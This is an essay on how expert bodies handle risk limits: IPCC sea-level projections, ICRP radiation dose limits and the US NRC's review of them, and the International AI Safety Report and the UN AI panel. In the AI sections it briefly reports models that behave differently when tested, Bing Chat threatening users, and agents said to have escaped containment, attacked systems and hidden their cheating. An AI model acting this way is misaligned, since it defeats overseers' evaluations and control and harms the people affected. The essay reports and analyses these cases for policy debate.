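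| Very high, with poorly understood ice-sheet processes | Approaching 2 m (low confidence) |

The last case reaches 5 m by 2150, and by 2300 the rise could exceed 15 m (Turner 2023, *Illustrative Multi Centennial Projections of Global Mean Sea Level Rise*). The IPCC's chart shows this case as a dashed line outside the shaded ranges, which is much harder to miss than a bullet point under a table. The IPCC does not have to tell planners how high to build. A town replacing its promenade can plan for the likely range and raise the wall later if necessary, while the owners of a coastal nuclear power station may want to plan for 2 m from the start.

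Readers can still misread it. The dashed line marks the 83rd percentile of the projections that include these processes, so about one in six goes higher, but a reader could take the line for a new maximum. The name "low-likelihood" is also misleading, because the IPCC's definition includes outcomes whose probability is "not well known". Somebody who sees only the label will conclude that the experts have judged the danger to be small. The case also assumes very high emissions. Turner notes that the IPCC gave no assessed projection for 2300 under its intermediate scenario, which is closer to where current policies lead.

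Later research has not settled how much Antarctica will add to sea level. *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties in the future evolution* (2025) gives probabilities for Antarctica where the IPCC had low confidence, and finds the eventual collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet virtually certain if warming is very strong early in the millennium. The timing is much less clear. According to *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* (2025), most of the models it reviews predict only a few tens of centimetres of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2200, even under very high emissions, while one predicts 5 m. Averaging those results would give a figure that none of the models predicts, so a panel does better to report both and explain which ice-sheet processes cause the difference.

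## Radiation limits: one body assesses, another recommends

In radiation protection, an expert body recommends limits, and most governments adopt them. The present limits come from the ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991). They allow members of the public 1 millisievert (mSv) a year from human activities, not counting medical treatment. People who work with radiation may receive an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The sievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the harm different types of radiation do to different organs. A chest X-ray delivers about 0.1 mSv.

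The ICRP's recommended dose limits are the main counter-example to the IPCC's rule, and the evidence behind them is not especially good. The ICRP acknowledged that there was little direct evidence of harm at or below the doses it recommended as limits.

### From assessment to law

A limit passes through four sets of hands.

1. Assessment. The UN General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in December 1955. Its job, as IRPA's *UNSCEAR* describes it, is to assess and report levels and effects of exposure. It does not set limits.

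2. Recommendation. The ICRP is a non-governmental body that grew out of a 1928 congress of radiologists. It decides how much exposure is tolerable and recommends numbers.

3. International standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) turns the recommendations into safety standards for its member states.

4. Law. National governments make the limits binding. The ICRP has said that nearly all countries put its 1990 limits into their legislation.

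The roles of UNSCEAR and the ICRP overlap, because the ICRP also does a good deal of assessment. It reviews new data every year, and its 1990 report has a long annex on the biological effects of radiation. But a government that distrusts the ICRP's view of the risk can compare it with that of UNSCEAR, which has no recommended limit to defend.

### The risk of a year at the limit

To get from a dose to a risk, the ICRP relies on the linear no-threshold model. It assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero:

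extra lifetime risk of fatal cancer = dose in sieverts × risk per sievert

The ICRP's 1990 figures imply a risk of about 4% per sievert for adult workers. The usual figure for the whole population is about 5%, because children are more sensitive.

| | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Annual limit | 20 mSv (0.02 Sv) | 1 mSv (0.001 Sv) |
| Risk per sievert | About 4% | About 5% |
| Risk from one year at the limit | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 20,000 |
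| Risk from every year at the limit | 3.6% over 47 working years | 0.4% over 80 years |

The worker's risk is 16 times that of a member of the public. These figures are for planning, and UNSCEAR is wary of other uses. According to World Nuclear News' *UN approves radiation advice*, UNSCEAR's advice covers what scientists can properly say about health effects in individuals and large populations. UNSCEAR recommends against multiplying very low doses by large numbers of people to predict how many will die.

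### How the ICRP chose 20 mSv

The ICRP's previous recommendations, from 1977, allowed workers 50 mSv a year. The ICRP had tried to justify that limit by comparing the risk of radiation work with the rate of fatal accidents in other, fairly safe industries. By 1990 it considered the comparison unsatisfactory because safety standards varied between countries and over time, the accident rates were averages for whole industries while a dose limit applies to one person, and there was little reason to think that society expected the same safety in every industry.

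The new method first sorted exposures into three categories. An "unacceptable" exposure is one that nobody should have to accept in normal work, a "tolerable" one is unwelcome but bearable, and an "acceptable" one needs no further improvement. The ICRP set the limit at the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable. It then calculated how each of four possible annual doses would affect someone who received it every year of a working life from 18 to 65.

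| Annual dose | Chance of dying from it | Average loss of life expectancy at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mSv | 1.8% | 0.2 years |
| 20 mSv | 3.6% | 0.5 years |
| 30 mSv | 5.3% | 0.7 years |
| 50 mSv | 8.6% | 1.1 years |

Most of the deaths would occur at around age 70 to 80, and each would shorten a life by about 13 years. The ICRP also counted non-fatal cancers and hereditary disorders, which raised the total harm at 20 mSv to the equivalent of about 5%.

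It judged that 50 mSv was probably too high. It wrote that a more than 8% chance of the job killing the worker "would be widely seen as excessive", particularly in new occupations that ought to set an example. It settled on about 1 sievert over a working life, or roughly 20 mSv a year, using an approach it called "inevitably subjective".

Much like the IPCC's carbon budget table, the ICRP's analysis lists several limits and the consequences of each. But the ICRP then chose one of the limits. In the passage where it does so, it cites no survey of workers or anyone else to show what people would find excessive. It does show all its calculations, however, so a government that considers 3.6% too high can look up the figure for 10 mSv.

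Estimates of the risk had changed more than the tolerance for it. Based on the data available in 1977, 50 mSv a year over a slightly shorter career carried a 2.9% chance of death. By 1990 the estimate for the same annual dose had roughly tripled, and the new limit brought the estimated risk back to about the 1977 level. The ICRP says it did not use the 1977 figures to choose the new limit, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

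The public limit was harder to set. The ICRP calculated the effects of 1 to 5 mSv a year and found that they gave "no easy basis for a judgement", though they suggested a limit not much above 1 mSv, so it also looked at natural radiation. Leaving out radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground, people receive about 1 mSv a year from nature, and at least twice that at high altitudes or in some geological areas. Hardly anyone thinks the difference is a reason not to live in the mountains. The argument from natural radiation is weaker than the one for workers, since people may reasonably object to a risk from a company's reactor that they would accept from nature.

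The ICRP (2007) kept both limits in its next full recommendations. It began reviewing those in 2021 and has not yet replaced them.

### Where the ICRP declines to give a number

The limits do not apply to patients, because a cap on dose could stop a doctor from giving treatment that would do more good than harm. The ICRP also recommends against using the limits to decide what to do after an accident. Moving people out of their homes can be traumatic, and a fixed limit might require it even when it would spare them only a trivial dose.

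For radon in houses, the ICRP suggested that each country choose its own level for taking action. The best choice might be one that picks out "a significant, but not unmanageable, number of houses", which depends on the country. The ICRP accepted that societies might also differ on what risk is tolerable at work, but there it wanted countries to keep the same limit and apply stricter constraints beneath it where they saw fit.

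It also always intended the limit as a backstop. Employers are supposed to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account, and the limit is there for when that fails. A worker who receives 19 mSv a year is within the limit, but if a cheap screen would halve the dose, the employer should install it.

### The dispute over low doses

Much of the evidence on radiation and cancer comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Their risk of solid cancers, which exclude leukaemia and other blood cancers, is proportional to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, chance and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

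About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, which makes a small increase from radiation hard to detect. Suppose researchers compare two equal groups, one exposed and one not, and follow everyone until death. If the risk is 5% per sievert, a dose of 100 mSv adds half a percentage point to the 20%. By a rough calculation, each group needs about 50,000 people for that difference to reach twice its standard error. At 10 mSv each group needs about 5 million, and at 1 mSv about 500 million. Dividing the dose by ten multiplies the number of people needed by a hundred, so more research of this kind will never directly test the public limit.

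The workers' limit has firmer support. A full career at 20 mSv a year adds up to nearly 1 sievert, well within the range where survivors developed extra cancers. The survivors received their doses almost at once, though, and a dose spread over decades probably does less harm. The ICRP allows for this by dividing the slope of the line by two, a factor that is a matter of judgment.

Some critics of the model think radiation below a certain threshold does no harm, because cells repair the damage. Others argue that small doses are good for people, an idea called hormesis. In 2015 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, received three petitions based on such arguments. Their requests included doubling the workers' limit to 100 mSv and raising the public limit to match. The NRC denied the petitions in 2021, having found no compelling evidence that hormesis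 was a valid basis for regulation.

The case against a threshold is mostly biological. A threshold could exist only if DNA repair worked perfectly at low doses or a single track of radiation could do no damage, and most experts doubt both. According to a 2020 analysis, any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. None of this proves that risk stays linear with dose below the range of the data. In 2007, the ICRP itself described the epidemiological support for the model as considerable but not decisive.

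The ICRP has been fairly open about how it handles the gap. In 1990 it said it used neither the most pessimistic nor the most optimistic reading of the data, but estimates "not likely to underestimate the consequences". This was a judgment about inductive risk, in which the ICRP treated an underestimate as the worse mistake. When the IPCC faced a similar gap in 2007, it left the acceleration of the ice sheets out of its sea-level range, whereas the ICRP filled its gap with a cautious assumption. That assumption gave regulators a number they could use, but critics attacked it for decades.

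### The American exception

The United States has never adopted the 20 mSv limit. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), the country had just finished a long revision of its own rules when the 1990 recommendations appeared, and did not want to reopen them. It kept 50 mSv for workers but adopted the 1 mSv limit for the public. In 2012 the NRC's staff proposed lowering the workers' limit, and the commissioners refused. The NRC has argued that most workers receive far less than 50 mSv and that changing the rules is expensive.

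For more than 30 years, American regulators rejected the ICRP's recommended limit but kept using the linear no-threshold model. Their example weakens one argument for the IPCC not recommending policy, which is that a government that dislikes a recommendation will also reject the science.

The White House then attacked the model too. In a May 2025 executive order intended to speed up reactor construction, it told the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, claiming that they "lack sound scientific basis" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). In March 2026, E&E News reported, citing anonymous sources, that a draft rule would drop the model (*NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard*).

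In its July proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the linear model as the best available basis for regulation, saying that nobody has produced an alternative that regulators could use. It also finds no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer. The agency was under orders to reconsider the science, and it reached much the same answer after looking at the evidence, which is a point in the model's favour.

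The NRC proposes to remove ALARA instead. It argues that "reasonably" has lost its force, and that companies keep spending to reduce doses that are already tiny. New rules would require specific measures as doses rise, such as training for workers who may receive more than 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring above 5 mSv. The NRC gives $5,200 for each 10 mSv spared to one person as an example of a reasonable ceiling on spending. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, 10 mSv carries a risk of 1 in 2,000, so the ceiling comes to about $10 million per death avoided, which is also a risk tolerance and is more explicit than "reasonably achievable".

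The proposal would keep the basic limits but make higher public doses possible case by case. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told McDermott (2026) that the NRC should improve ALARA and keep it, since the principle already takes cost into account (*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). Kathryn Higley, president of the US council that advises on radiation protection, liked parts of the proposal but was concerned about keeping the 50 mSv limit. She said the country may need to align with the ICRP if ALARA is eliminated.

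Higley makes a good point. The ICRP recommended a limit and ALARA together, but a body that recommends a package cannot stop governments from adopting only the parts they like. The United States would be left with the limit the ICRP judged too high in 1990 and without the rule that has kept doses far below it. The NRC replies that its limits are safe and that work in high-radiation areas is slow and costly, so employers have their own reasons to avoid it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

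### Who chooses the number

Critics object that the ICRP is a small group that chooses its own members, largely from institutions that use or regulate radiation. The 1990 report offers some support for this criticism. It gives the chairman's address as Argentina's atomic energy commission, and seven of the nine members of the task group that drafted the text also sat on the 13-member commission that adopted it. No government had a veto, so the ICRP avoided anything like the IPCC's week in Berlin. But the people who decided that a 3.6% chance of death was barely tolerable were unelected.

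The ICRP has since become more open. It spent nearly a decade on its 2007 recommendations, and it says the public consultation on them was its most extensive until then. It also publishes the names of the organisations that give it grants. Outsiders can object during consultation, but the same commission still decides what to recommend.

The best defence of recommending a limit is that some countries can't work one out themselves. A country with a few dozen hospital X-ray machines may have nobody who can estimate cancer risks from survivor data, let alone run the comparison of four doses. It still needs a limit for its radiographers, and it can copy the 20 mSv one. If it had only a report describing the evidence, it would have to guess, or borrow a limit that a richer neighbour had set with its own industry in mind. Countries with more expertise can set a different limit, as the United States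 has.

### What made recommending possible

Regulators and employers agree on what to measure. A worker can wear a badge that records external radiation, and a regulator in any country can read the result. The ICRP describes effective dose, the quantity behind the limits, as internationally accepted. Effective dose depends on judgments, because the ICRP averages over age, sex and populations to produce a single figure. But once people accept this measure, they can at least tell whether someone has exceeded the limit.

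UNSCEAR also helps, because it can revise its view of the risk without having to defend a limit of 1 mSv or 20 mSv. It has described its position as "independent and neutral". The arrangement did not protect the linear model from the White House, but it let the NRC check the model against the views of bodies other than the one whose limit it had rejected.

The ICRP could also draw on decades of data from people whom radiation had already harmed. But it began recommending limits long before it had those data, and the early ones were much too high. By its own rough comparison, the workers' limit fell by a factor of about three between 1934 and 1950 and by another factor of three by 1958, when it reached 50 mSv a year. That puts the 1934 limit at around 450 mSv, more than 20 times the present one. The ICRP set it mainly to prevent injuries that doctors could see, and cancer takes years to appear.

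## The International AI Safety Report

When governments began to worry about advanced AI in 2023, nobody assessed its risks for them as the IPCC does for the climate, or recommended limits as the ICRP does for radiation. That October, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a new organisation, inspired by the IPCC, that would concentrate on assessing and validating the scientific evidence about what AI systems can do. The proposal's seven authors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic.

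Suleyman, in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, listed questions for such a panel to answer: which models exist, what they can do, what risks they carry and where they might be in three years. He also hoped the panel would shape norms for reporting on AI, but none of his questions was about where governments should set limits. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also wanted an IPCC-like body, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

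Others were less keen on an IPCC for AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* called the IPCC's reports "supposedly authoritative" and expected an AI version to summarise policy options as well as risks. Trager's *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) raised the more practical problem that there was little existing research on advanced AI for a panel to review.

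### From Bletchley to the second edition

Governments took up a smaller version of the idea within days. In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, they agreed to support a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montréal. The UK government (2023) announced that the report would assess existing research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI and set priorities for further research. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* requires reports to be "neutral on policy issues" and make no policy recommendations. This wording is close to that of the IPCC, which the UK government acknowledged as an inspiration.

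An interim report followed in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. AI was changing too fast for an annual report, so the team added two shorter updates that autumn. The first, in October, covered capabilities, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition came out in February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025. It was still the current edition that autumn, when *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cited it alongside the first report of the UN's new panel.

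### Who has the last word

More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to three groups of reviewers: senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers consider all this feedback and use it where they think it appropriate. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the chair has the final say. Unlike an IPCC summary, the report does not go through line-by-line approval by governments.

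The most obvious gain is speed. The 2026 edition appeared about two months after its cut-off date for evidence. The writers can also keep material that a government might dislike. For example, Bengio and colleagues include a chart showing that 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024 came from the United States, 24.2% from China and about 12% from everywhere else. No delegation had the power to remove it, whereas governments in Berlin deleted charts that grouped countries in unwelcome ways.

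No government has committed itself to any of the report's text. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of the governments that supported it. A minister who dislikes a finding can therefore ignore it without contradicting anything the government has signed. Formal government approval might not have added much, since the United States approved the IPCC's 1.5 °C summary in 2018 and then refused to welcome it. The report also depends heavily on one person, its chair Yoshua Bengio, whom the British government chose, and on a secretariat shared between his institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The UK government (2025) described the secretariat as a stopgap until the report has a long-term international home.

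The process was tested in 2026, when the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. The new edition names 29 countries that nominated advisers, including China but not the United States. Under the IPCC's rules, an American objection could have delayed the summary or removed much of its content. This report was still published, with dozens of American contributors and with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among its reviewers, but it lost the involvement of the government with the most power over those companies.

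### Thresholds and if-then commitments

The 2026 edition discusses limits at length, but almost entirely those that companies have set for themselves. In 2025, twelve developers published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks from their most advanced models. Most frameworks are based on if-then commitments, promises to take a particular step if a model reaches a particular capability. For instance, a company might promise to tighten security and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

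If-then commitments resemble the conditional statements in climate science, except that the part after "then" is a decision by the company rather than a finding that anyone can check. A company that makes such a commitment has already judged how dangerous a model may become before the company must respond.

The frameworks disagree about that. At the end of 2025, some of the strictest tiers looked like this:

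| Developer | What triggers the tier | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model could create unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | Halt development until safeguards meet a set standard |
| Meta | "Critical" risk | Stop development |
| Amazon | Model could do significant public harm if misused | No public release without appropriate safeguards |
| Nvidia | Highest of five risk scores | Detailed assessment, approved by a committee such as its own ethics committee |
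| xAI | Scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities | Heightened safeguards |

Bengio and colleagues write that outsiders have done little to check whether companies keep to these documents, and that a study found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They also say there is no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a model's risk is acceptable.

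The International AI Safety Report also identifies a flaw in one popular way of setting limits. Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies, but small additions can accumulate. If each release raises the total risk by 10%, which might look tolerable every time, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6. A government can use that finding however much risk it is willing to accept.

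But the report does not rank the frameworks or say that any threshold is too high. It likewise only describes red lines, listing them in a table of risk-management methods and noting that they are hard to agree on and enforce. Bengio and colleagues write that it is difficult even to assess when mandatory safeguards would be warranted for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Capabilities might also combine in ways nobody understands, so a model could become dangerous without crossing any single threshold.

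### Biological risk when tests are inconclusive

Three of these companies had to apply their thresholds in 2025 without knowing whether their models had crossed them. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind had set an alert to go off before a model reached its threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered it.

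Bengio and colleagues report these precautions without saying whether the companies were right to take them. The evidence they review is mixed. One model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Earlier trials of how much AI helps novices found little or no effect, but they were small and used models that soon became outdated. A more recent trial found that AI helped substantially on tasks meant to stand in for acquiring a weapon. Some experts still think equipment, materials and practical difficulty are the main obstacles.

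More testing would be difficult. A realistic trial could break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, so researchers mostly use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments classify much of the other relevant data. The report concludes that there is "substantial uncertainty" about the real-world risk, which is accurate but adds little to what a government already knew. The report could have gone further without recommending a threshold, for example by explaining what kind of trial, and what result, would justify lifting the safeguards.

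### Four scenarios for 2030

For the 2026 edition, the team worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030, each with a historical parallel.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
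| Progress slows | Useful assistants that still struggle to learn new skills | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing |

The report calls all four plausible but gives no probabilities for them. It does include forecasts on a related question, whether AI progress will speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two. AI forecasting specialists put the chance at 20%, and skilled general forecasters at 8%.

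The OECD scenarios are less useful for setting limits than the IPCC's pathways, which start from a limit and show what meeting it would require. The scenarios start from today's technology and describe where it may lead. They do not identify which safeguards each future would need or what those would cost, so a government that wanted to rule out the fourth scenario would not learn how from them.

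They also became outdated quickly. In early 2026 the report estimated that AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert about 30 minutes, with 80% reliability. It said this length had been doubling every seven months, and that at this rate AI would complete tasks lasting days by the end of the decade. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The two figures may not assume the same reliability, but progress has already gone well beyond the 2025 level near which one scenario had it stalling.

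### Where description becomes advice

The International AI Safety Report states several times that it does not recommend policy. The introductory pages say that it "does not make specific policy recommendations", and the conclusion says that it "is not prescriptive about what should be done". The section on risk management puts recommendations outside its scope.

A few passages lean toward making recommendations. The clearest concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. To avoid catastrophic harm, the report says, their developers "should not release models without evaluating risks". The section on cyberattacks says policymakers "must therefore strike a careful balance", which includes supporting open research where it helps defenders and adding safeguards against the spread of offensive tools. Elsewhere the report calls planning for several scenarios "essential".

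These are at most minor breaches. The advice about open-weight models is nearly a conditional statement, since it starts from the goal of avoiding catastrophe, which hardly anyone rejects. It also doesn't cover what a developer should do with a bad result. The other passages also recommend a procedure, such as testing or planning, and leave the acceptable level of risk open. The writers evidently found it easier to agree that developers should look for dangers than on how much danger is too much.

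Readers may still find more advice in the report than was intended. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, writes that it "highlights practical approaches" to reducing severe failures, and gives capability thresholds and if-then commitments as examples. The main text describes both and calls the effectiveness of the frameworks uncertain, but in the foreword the description starts to sound like an endorsement. This is a much milder case than Copenhagen, where governments attributed the 2 °C limit to science.

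### The evidence dilemma

The report cites the evidence dilemma as the reason it is needed. Governments risk either adopting bad rules too early or leaving people unprotected while they wait. The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, restated the problem in July 2026. As Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) summarised it, the evidence may become clear only when it is too late to act, a version that leaves out the danger of acting too soon.

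Some arithmetic shows what the dilemma depends on. Suppose a government would act on what it knows today but could instead wait for a study. As before, p is the probability that a model has crossed a threshold and C is the cost of a false alarm. Let h be the harm during the wait if the danger is real, and q the probability that the study gives a clear answer. If the study is inconclusive, the government acts anyway.

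Acting now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Waiting costs p × h, plus (1 − p) × (1 − q) × C for the cases where the study settles nothing and the alarm turns out to be false. So waiting is better only if

p × h < q × (1 − p) × C

If p is 5% and the study is certain to settle the question, the government should wait unless the harm in the meantime would exceed 19 times the cost of a false alarm. If the study has a 10% chance of settling it, the threshold falls to 1.9 times that cost. The calculation assumes that the government cannot undo a rule. A rule with an expiry date would lower the cost of acting early.

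Much therefore depends on q, and Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to think it is low. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a reassuring result may be weak evidence of safety. Developers keep private much of what they know about training data and internal tests. A leading model can also cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so most researchers can't afford to replicate one independently.

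### Does thin evidence justify delay?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from appearing. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure. A legal duty to publish might have produced that report, but waiting longer would not have.

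Casper and colleagues' solution is to separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since these rules produce the missing evidence. They propose fifteen process rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

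They also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which demanded more proof to delay regulation. The comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong for AI. There was already a good deal of evidence against cigarette makers by the time they were calling for more research, whereas evidence about future AI systems is thin.

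One of the main articles that Casper and colleagues criticize is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors. It argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues call its four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and a blueprint of possible responses, too vague to act on. They also object that the article did not list five of its authors' ties to companies. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers deserved to know about those ties, but they don't make the article's argument wrong.

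The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and a slightly larger group returned to the subject in *Science* in 2025, arguing that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. The group included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-written the 2023 proposal for an IPCC-like panel. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do when a danger looks serious but the evidence is poor. A binding cap on AI capabilities would be both substantive and highly committal, so neither side offers much support for a panel recommending one on today's evidence, though both offer some support for a panel recommending testing and disclosure.

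Governments have begun to adopt rules of this kind. By the 2026 edition, California required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the European Union had issued a code of practice to help companies comply with its new legal requirements. It was too early to judge the effects. Disclosure rules will raise q only to a limited extent, because a company cannot disclose what its tests failed to detect.

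### Speculative risks

Other critics think the debate gives too much weight to dangers that nobody has observed. In a passage from their book *AI Snake Oil* that Casper and colleagues quote, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost everything) because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". The investor Martin Casado objects that discussion of AI's marginal risks still rests on "research questions and hypotheticals".

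This objection applies more strongly to the 2026 edition than to the first. The 2025 report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, on which researchers have plenty of data. The new edition dropped these topics to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, because the evidence there is thinnest. Its writers expected the UN panel to cover the broader harms. That is a sensible division of labour, but a minister who reads only this report will think more about bioweapons than about biased hiring software, even if each chapter is balanced.

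Within its narrower scope, the report handles speculation fairly carefully. The chapter on loss of control states that some experts consider such scenarios implausible while others think human extinction is possible, and that systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. Narayanan served as a senior adviser, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Casper were in the writing group. Because critics on several sides of the argument were involved, the report was more likely to describe the evidence dilemma than to resolve it.

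Events have since weakened the claim that loss of control is purely hypothetical. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, described AI agents that had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. These incidents give researchers some of the past data that Narayanan and Kapoor said was missing, but they do not establish how likely a catastrophe is, so the pair's doubt about probabilities still stands.

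## The UN scientific panel on AI

Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel has a mandate that governments negotiated line by line. They adopted it on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The panel's 40 experts are to assess existing research on AI and issue "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", with shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The IPCC describes itself in similar terms. The United Nations' *FAQ* states more bluntly that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

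### How "non-prescriptive" entered the mandate

The word was missing from the early drafts.

| Text (2025) | What the panel would produce | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Assessments at least once a year, plus "early warnings" | Suggest topics through a Global Dialogue |
| Zero draft, 19 March | An annual report "synthesizing key AI research trends" | Elect 40 advisers to assist 20 experts |
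| First revision, 15 May | A "policy-relevant" report | Discuss the panel's work twice a year in a new Plenary on AI |
| Second revision, 4 June | A "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report | Appoint 40 members from a closed list, with no Plenary |
| Final text, 26 August | The same, with "evidence-based" assessments | The same, with up to two sessions a year to give the panel their views |

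The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarised governments' first consultations. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) and the technology trade association CCIA (2025) then commented on the zero draft. Both wanted the text to say that the panel would build on existing research, and the final version does. Neither asked governments to rule out recommendations from the panel. The second revision ruled them out, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

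The same revision removed the Plenary on AI. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, this would have been a standing body of governments that gave the panel input and elected half of the committee that appointed its members. Governments therefore gave up a channel for influencing the panel in the same draft that limited what the panel could say. The drafts do not show whether anyone traded one for the other, but the trade would have been reasonable, because a government that cannot edit a report has more reason to want a promise that the report will not prescribe policy.

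In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes negotiating over the panel on behalf of a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. The UN panel has to write its own procedures, unlike the IPCC, whose member governments decide them.

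The promise of "early warnings" also disappeared from the mandate, although the United Nations still describes the panel as an early-warning system. Warnings are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "non-prescriptive", because issuing one requires deciding that a danger is probable or serious enough to justify it. Setting a capability threshold requires the same judgment about false alarms and missed dangers.

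### No military AI

Governments also narrowed the panel's scope. The second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* mentioned the "non-military domain" only in describing an earlier agreement. The third revision limited the resolution itself to that domain, and the fourth limited all of the panel's work to it.

The panel regards military uses of AI as outside its mandate, which would complicate any limit it might recommend. The same model can help a criminal, a hobbyist or an army, and a test of its capabilities gives the same result whoever uses it. The panel may discuss whether AI helps private groups make biological weapons, but not the military side of that risk. A threshold based only on the danger from private groups would leave out the military harm, so it would tend to be too lenient. The panel also does not consider autonomous weapons, an obvious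 candidate for a red line.

### The vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, recommended 19 women and 21 men. The resolution allows at most two members from any one country, and the United States and China each have two.

Governments had adopted the resolution by consensus, which *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, described as a sign of broad support. Six months later, on 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

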